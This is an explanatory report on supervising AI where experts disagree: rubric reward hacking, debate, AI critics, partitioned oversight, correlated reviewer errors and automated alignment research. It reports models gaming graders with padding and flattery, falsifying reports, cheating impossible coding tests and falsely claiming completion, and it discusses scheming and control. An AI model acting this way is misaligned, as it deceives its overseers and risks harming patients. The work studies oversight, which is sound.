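The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar change when they tested whether the model would falsify reports. Later versions also sided more with the grader on average on harmless matters, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in code, although the trend was weak in some tests.

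None of these tasks involved disputed expert advice, and models that the public uses have had safety training. But the problem could be worse where experts disagree. A programmer can sometimes run the code and discover that a model was only trying to satisfy its grader. If an AI learned that its psychiatric answers would go to a rater who insists on reminders that it is not a professional, it could add that reminder to every answer. Its scores would rise, but they wouldn't show whether patients were better off.

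### Rubrics and what they leave out

Developers increasingly use *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria that an AI grader marks as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats training on checkable answers as a special case in which the rubric's only criterion is that the answer is correct. A medical rubric might include "recommends antibiotics" and "mentions kidney function". Experts may find it easier to agree on such criteria than on an overall score.

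In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI grader, and had three more capable AI models check the results. Of the medical criteria that the weak grader newly credited, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In the rejected cases, the answer had typically met only part of the criterion, implied something without stating it, or just been on the right topic. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

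Using a better grader solved only part of the problem. With the rubric, the checkers preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong grader over the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable.

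The checkers were also AI models and may share preferences that doctors don't have. The researchers also ran each version of the training only once. Even so, the result suggests a risk in training only on what experts agree about. Specialists will readily agree that a sepsis plan should mention antibiotics, kidney function and the danger of too much fluid, but they won't agree on the dose. A rubric limited to agreed points therefore has to omit the dose or accept a wide range. An AI could then earn full marks for a plan that includes every warning but gives a poor dose.

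Developers have some partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step of training, so that the AI can't rely on a fixed template. Mahmoud and colleagues found that developers can tell when to stop training by tracking how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when it can see the rubric. With the weak grader, this measure levelled off or fell once the model had stopped improving, while the grader's scores kept rising. Developers can also look for habits that AI graders are known to reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among them.

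Developers should also test an AI grader against experts on the specific task it will grade. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best AI grader on one set of emergency cases agreed with physicians 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 88% of the time. On a set of difficult published cases, the figures were 87% and 95%. No model matched physicians on all five tasks without special training by the researchers.

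A hospital that trains an AI on its doctors' judgments could leave a few doctors from each school of thought out of the training data, then have both groups score the AI's advice as training proceeds. If scores keep rising among the doctors who supplied the data but not among the others, the AI is probably learning the first group's habits. If scores rise in both groups, the advice may be getting better, or the AI may have found a style that doctors of every school like. The hospital would have to track patients' outcomes to find out which.

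## Supervising AI on questions that experts cannot settle

The hospital's checks all depend on doctors who can judge at least part of the AI's advice. Judging it gets harder as the AI comes to know more than they do. Suppose an early version makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are unusual and 40 of the unusual ones are mistakes. A reviewer who rejects everything unusual will be right in four out of five rejections. A much better version might make 200 unusual recommendations, with only 20 mistakes among them. The same reviewer would then reject 180 sound recommendations to stop 20 bad ones.

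The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, because reviewers look for the kinds of mistakes people make. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes a test of whether another AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. The agent names the file "scheming_test.py", which could alert the AI being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not look for it. Training on reviewers' approval makes the problem worse, because it removes only the mistakes they notice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human judgment as fast becoming the weak point in oversight, as AI systems produce longer and more complex work.

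Researchers have proposed several ways for people to check an AI that knows more than they do. They nearly always test these methods on questions with known answers, because otherwise they could not score the results. A method that works on those questions may still fail when experts dispute the answer.

### Debate between two AIs

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. For the sepsis patient, one copy of an AI would argue for one litre of fluid and another copy for three. Each would attack the other's claims over several rounds, and the doctor would then pick the winner. She would only have to tell which case had survived the attacks, not work out the answer herself. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, since a liar has to keep a false story consistent while an equally able opponent looks for flaws in it.

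Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. Each judge gave an answer, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or a single copy that argued for one side. The single adviser was assigned the correct side about half the time. Judges then answered again, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind:

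| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before single adviser | Right after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 percentage points. The paper's summary gives the benefit as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics because it compares accuracy after debate with accuracy after hearing a single adviser, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When the single adviser argued against judges who had started with the right answer, they kept that answer only 49% of the time.

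Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific topics that few people know about. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging, but random guessing would have scored 50%, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower.

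When weaker AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen AI, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen AI became stronger.

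A debater can also mislead without saying anything false, a problem that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines. The AI arguing for one litre could truthfully say that patients who got one litre died less often, but leave out that they were less ill to begin with. Its opponent should point this out, but the judge still has to understand why it matters.

None of these experiments shows what happens when experts dispute the answer. Rahman and colleagues took their claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers, and dropped those that could not be verified. Their judges disagreed with one another, but the right answers were known. With the sepsis doses, perhaps neither debater has the advantage of arguing for the right answer, and a doctor who usually gives one litre may simply find that side more convincing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when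 Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested AI judges on subjective questions, and the judges' prior beliefs significantly affected their verdicts.

Debate may be more useful for finding out what a disagreement depends on. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AIs work together to reduce a dispute to simpler points that a weak judge can check. On the sepsis doses, the AIs might find that both sides would give one litre if the patient's heart were weak, and an ultrasound scan could show whether it is. Or they might agree about the likely results but differ over which risk is worse, in which case the doctor should ask the family. A hospital that uses debate should therefore let the judge answer "neither" and ask her which fact would change her mind.

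### Reviewers who already trust the AI

In the debate experiments, the single adviser was wrong about half the time, so relying on its answers was a poor strategy. The AIs that people use are right more often, and their users know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this more realistic case in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each person first stated how likely each option was to be right, then read an answer from GPT-4. The freelancers knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final probability. Half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look into when checking its answer.

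GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so even after 20 minutes of research per question, neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was correct, which is an example of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Experts judged only 39% of the list's points likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, which may explain why the list was little help.

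In a smaller experiment with an older model, the researchers showed some people short AI-written arguments for both options, a minimal form of debate. Those people were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI beat both the AI and people working alone. On factual questions, people did best when they did not question the AI. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the AI's otherwise, but the pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. This strategy can beat the AI alone only while people know some answers that the AI gets wrong.

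An oversight method should therefore have to beat plain acceptance of the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with such a method than with a leading model that argued for whichever answer it thought was right. But they tested only simple methods on laypeople, and they say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. Doctors checking medical advice know much more than laypeople, although earlier experiments showed that they also over-rely on AI.

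Searching for evidence against the AI's advice has a further problem when experts dispute the answer. A doctor who looks for evidence against giving one litre of fluid will find some, and so will a doctor who looks for evidence against giving three. Finding such evidence is then a weak sign that the AI is wrong, and finding none is an equally weak sign that it is right.

### AI critics

A second AI can also act as a critic, listing faults in the first one's work for a person to check. Checking a fault is often much easier than finding it. If the critic points out that the first AI used the wrong weight for the patient, the doctor can confirm this in seconds.

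In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models find such faults. They collected long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, coding and Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. The best model named the same error as the experts in 80% of 160 flawed answers to medical questions, compared with 34% for a clinician working alone. A group might have done much better, since in a separate set of solutions to surgery questions, three clinicians voting together correctly described the errors in 85% of the flawed sentences, compared with 82% for the best model. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

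A model can detect that an answer is flawed without being able to identify the error. GPT-4o distinguished flawed science solutions from correct ones about as well as some stronger models did, but it was worse at identifying the errors. If a model only labels an answer "flawed", an overseer has no specific criticism to check.

Critics struggled most with bad reasoning that led to a correct conclusion. In 294 arguments that correctly judged whether a program worked, but for the wrong reasons, the best model identified the fault 40% of the time and human programmers 26%. The programmers often disagreed with each other about these faults, so some cases may have been ambiguous. Such errors matter in medicine because an AI that misreads one patient's kidney test but still recommends a sensible dose might misread the next patient's test and recommend a harmful one.

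The law, surgery and Lojban tests left out every sentence on which the experts had no majority verdict, so they can't show how critics perform on disputed answers. Whichever side of a dispute they were on, doctors would want to know if the AI had invented a trial, ignored an allergy or made an arithmetical mistake. But an objection that most specialists would give more fluid shows only that the advice is unusual. A critic trained on experts' corrections may often make such objections, and a doctor who always accepted them would lose the benefit of an AI that knew more than her colleagues.

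### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some problems cross so many fields that no single specialist can solve them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that the heart isn't the cause. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

Suppose each case has five possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. For each case, the hospital picks one of the five specialists at random and asks her whether the diagnosis from her field is correct. If she says yes, the hospital has the correct diagnosis. If she says no, she has ruled out one wrong diagnosis, and because the hospital picked her at random, each of the four wrong diagnoses was equally likely to be the one ruled out.

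The estimate uses the cases where the specialist said no. Let *K* be the number of options, *A* the AI's accuracy, and *q* the share of these cases in which the specialist ruled out the AI's own answer. This can happen only when the AI is wrong, which has probability 1 − *A*. The AI has then chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out that same one with probability 1 ÷ (*K* − 1). So:

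*q* = (1 − *A*) ÷ (*K* − 1)

Rearranging gives:

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *q*

If there are five options and specialists rule out the AI's answer 6% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − (4 × 0.06), or 76%. (The paper counts how often the AI avoids the ruled-out option. If that share is *p*, its formula is *A* = (*K* − 1) × *p* − (*K* − 2), which becomes the one above when *p* is replaced by 1 − *q*.)

Ruling out one option provides less information than giving the answer, so the hospital needs more cases. To match the precision of one known answer, it needs this many cases with an option ruled out:

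1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ *A*

In the example, it takes about five ruled-out options to match one known answer. With 800 cases that each have one ruled-out option, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's accuracy would run from about 69% to 83%. The method becomes impractical when there are many options and the AI is usually wrong. Yin and colleagues also asked a model to sort Japanese companies into 16 industries, and it was right only about 22% of the time. At that accuracy, it takes about 65 ruled-out options to match one known answer.

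On American medical licensing questions, accuracy estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 92.67% over three runs, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. The match was this close partly by luck, because a single estimate would typically be off by nearly 3 points. Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options as a training signal in an automatic search for better teams of AI agents, and the resulting teams outperformed hand-designed ones on three tests.

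However, no specialists took part in this. The researchers used known answers to choose which options to rule out, so they never ruled out a correct one. If real specialists wrongly rejected the correct answer 5% of the time when it fell in their own field, and made no other mistakes, the estimate for the AI that is right 76% of the time would drop to about 72%. That drop is tolerable, but the hospital would need some cases with known answers to find out how often its specialists are wrong.

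When experts dispute the answer, the estimate no longer measures accuracy. Suppose the options are five amounts of fluid, and the AI always recommends one litre. Half the doctors think one litre is right and half think three litres is. For each of 1,000 patients, the hospital picks an amount and a doctor at random and asks the doctor whether that amount is right. About 200 doctors will be asked about one litre, and 100 of them will reject it. Across all five amounts, doctors will reject 800, so *q* is 100 ÷ 800, or 12.5%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 50%. That is the share of doctors who favour one litre. The method is again a concordance test, and its result would be the same whichever amount was better for patients.

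Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the correct answer is ambiguous. In such cases, a specialist's warning that a dose is dangerous can still prevent the dose from being given, but it can't be used to score the AI.

### Reviewers who share mistakes

Overseers who don't trust one judge or critic often add more. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. But if all five make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Most groups fall somewhere in between:

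| Reviewers, each right 80% of the time | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| All wrong together on a tenth of questions, otherwise independent | 89% | 90% |
| Identical errors | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, 96 extra reviewers add one percentage point, because no number of reviewers can correct a mistake that they all make.

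Shared errors do the most damage when everyone agrees. Suppose a treatment was as likely to be safe as unsafe before the five reviewers looked at it, and all five then say it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are all wrong is about 1 in 1,000. If they share their errors, it is 1 in 5. An overseer who assumes the errors are independent when they are shared will be far too confident that the treatment is safe.

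AI reviewers are especially likely to share mistakes. Carro and colleagues compared panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies with panels of models from different companies. In each panel, they instructed some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. Panels of seven were not measurably more accurate than panels of three. In the seven-judge panels, discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of the copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which may have been chance.

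The copies tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies, outvoted judges who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so outvoted judges were more likely to adopt the correct answer when wrong than to give it up when right. This fits NOHARM, in which review by a different model improved medical advice slightly more than self-review.

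Human judges gained most when they voted separately. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident people more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among people who also discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. So the hospital should collect each reviewer's verdict before any discussion, as it did when it measured its doctors' disagreement.

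The hospital can also test whether its reviewers share mistakes by giving them old cases in which the AI made a known error. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors and are independent, about 4% of the errors will be missed by both. If both miss the same 15%, the second reviewer adds very little. The hospital can't run this test on the doses its doctors dispute. On those doses, the result of a vote among five reviewers depends on which school of thought has more members on the panel.

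### AI safety research as the hardest case

AI developers want to use AI agents for *alignment research*, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Bowkis and colleagues describe a common version of the plan. Each generation of AI helps people study the next one and estimate the probability that it is not *scheming*, meaning secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the new AI, which then helps to assess its successor. Over time, AI agents take over more of the work from people.

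Bowkis and colleagues set aside the danger that an AI might sabotage the research, and argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Much of the research consists of *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but they become dangerous when people's judgment about them is systematically wrong.

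One question that experts cannot settle is what an experiment shows. Developers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the powerful AI. Competent researchers can disagree about that judgment even when they agree on every number in the experiment.

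Another is combining results that may share a mistake. Suppose each of ten studies would wrongly clear a scheming AI 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would clear it only once in 10 billion. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how the AI works, with a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the scheming. All ten would then clear a scheming AI at least once in 20 times. Each study might be sound on its own terms, but it would be a mistake to treat them as ten independent pieces of evidence. AI agents make this mistake more likely because they share training data and methods, and because they can produce more studies than anyone has time to compare.

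Other sciences also have fuzzy tasks and shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. They had time to correct the error because it did no terrible harm in the meantime. A hospital can likewise return to an older version of its sepsis AI if more patients start to die. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a very powerful AI is safe may be unable to correct the mistake.

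The oversight methods described above help only partly. Debate and similar methods break a hard question into smaller ones, but experts will also disagree on some of these, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. The answers must then be recombined. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, one of the inventors of debate, say existing methods have no good way to do this when the answers may share errors.

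Such errors are plausible, but their frequency is harder to estimate. The paper cites evidence that AI agents already misreport their work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Developers have since released newer models, and people could catch many of these errors fairly easily. The paper does not measure whether AI-written research contains more undetected errors than human research.

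### The dispute over automating alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) separates empirical research, whose results people can check by experiment, from more conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate. He expects AI to be useful for empirical research first, and argues that this research could help people evaluate the conceptual work. For instance, AI agents could run thousands of experiments like those on debate, using questions with known answers, to find which methods help people catch errors. They could also study how training an AI on one kind of task changes its behaviour on others. Developers could then train an AI on tasks they can check and predict how well it would do on tasks they cannot check.

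Bowkis and colleagues list this last idea as one of two ways to make such training trustworthy, but they doubt that empirical work is as easy to check as it looks. An agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret an ambiguous result, and each decision is a small fuzzy task. Training an agent to predict the results of honesty tests will help only if the tests measure honesty. People can reliably check the conclusions only for AIs less capable than themselves, but the plan depends on those conclusions holding for more capable AIs.

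Carlsmith's side has a reasonable answer to the first objection. Human researchers make the same small judgments, but developers can rerun an AI agent 100 times on the same problem to see how often its conclusion changes, which nobody can do with a human. They can also plant errors in its material, keep a complete record of its work, and have another company's model repeat the study. These checks should expose many random errors and some of the strange ones. They are much less useful for catching a false assumption shared by every model and every human reviewer, the error that most worries Bowkis and colleagues.

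Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from research projects completed after the agents' training cutoff, then comparing their conclusions with what the researchers found. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them with AI help. If reviewers caught nearly all the hidden errors, including those that ran through several papers, that would support Carlsmith's view that evaluation can improve quickly enough. If they mostly caught errors within single papers, developers would have reason to keep people in charge of the final safety assessment. Neither result would show how well the methods work on arguments that no human can follow.

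For now, the argument is mostly about planned methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. Developers do use *control* techniques, which are meant to keep an AI from doing damage even if it is trying to. But developers can't use those techniques to determine when automated research has become too risky to continue. The paper proposes using comprehension audits alongside them.
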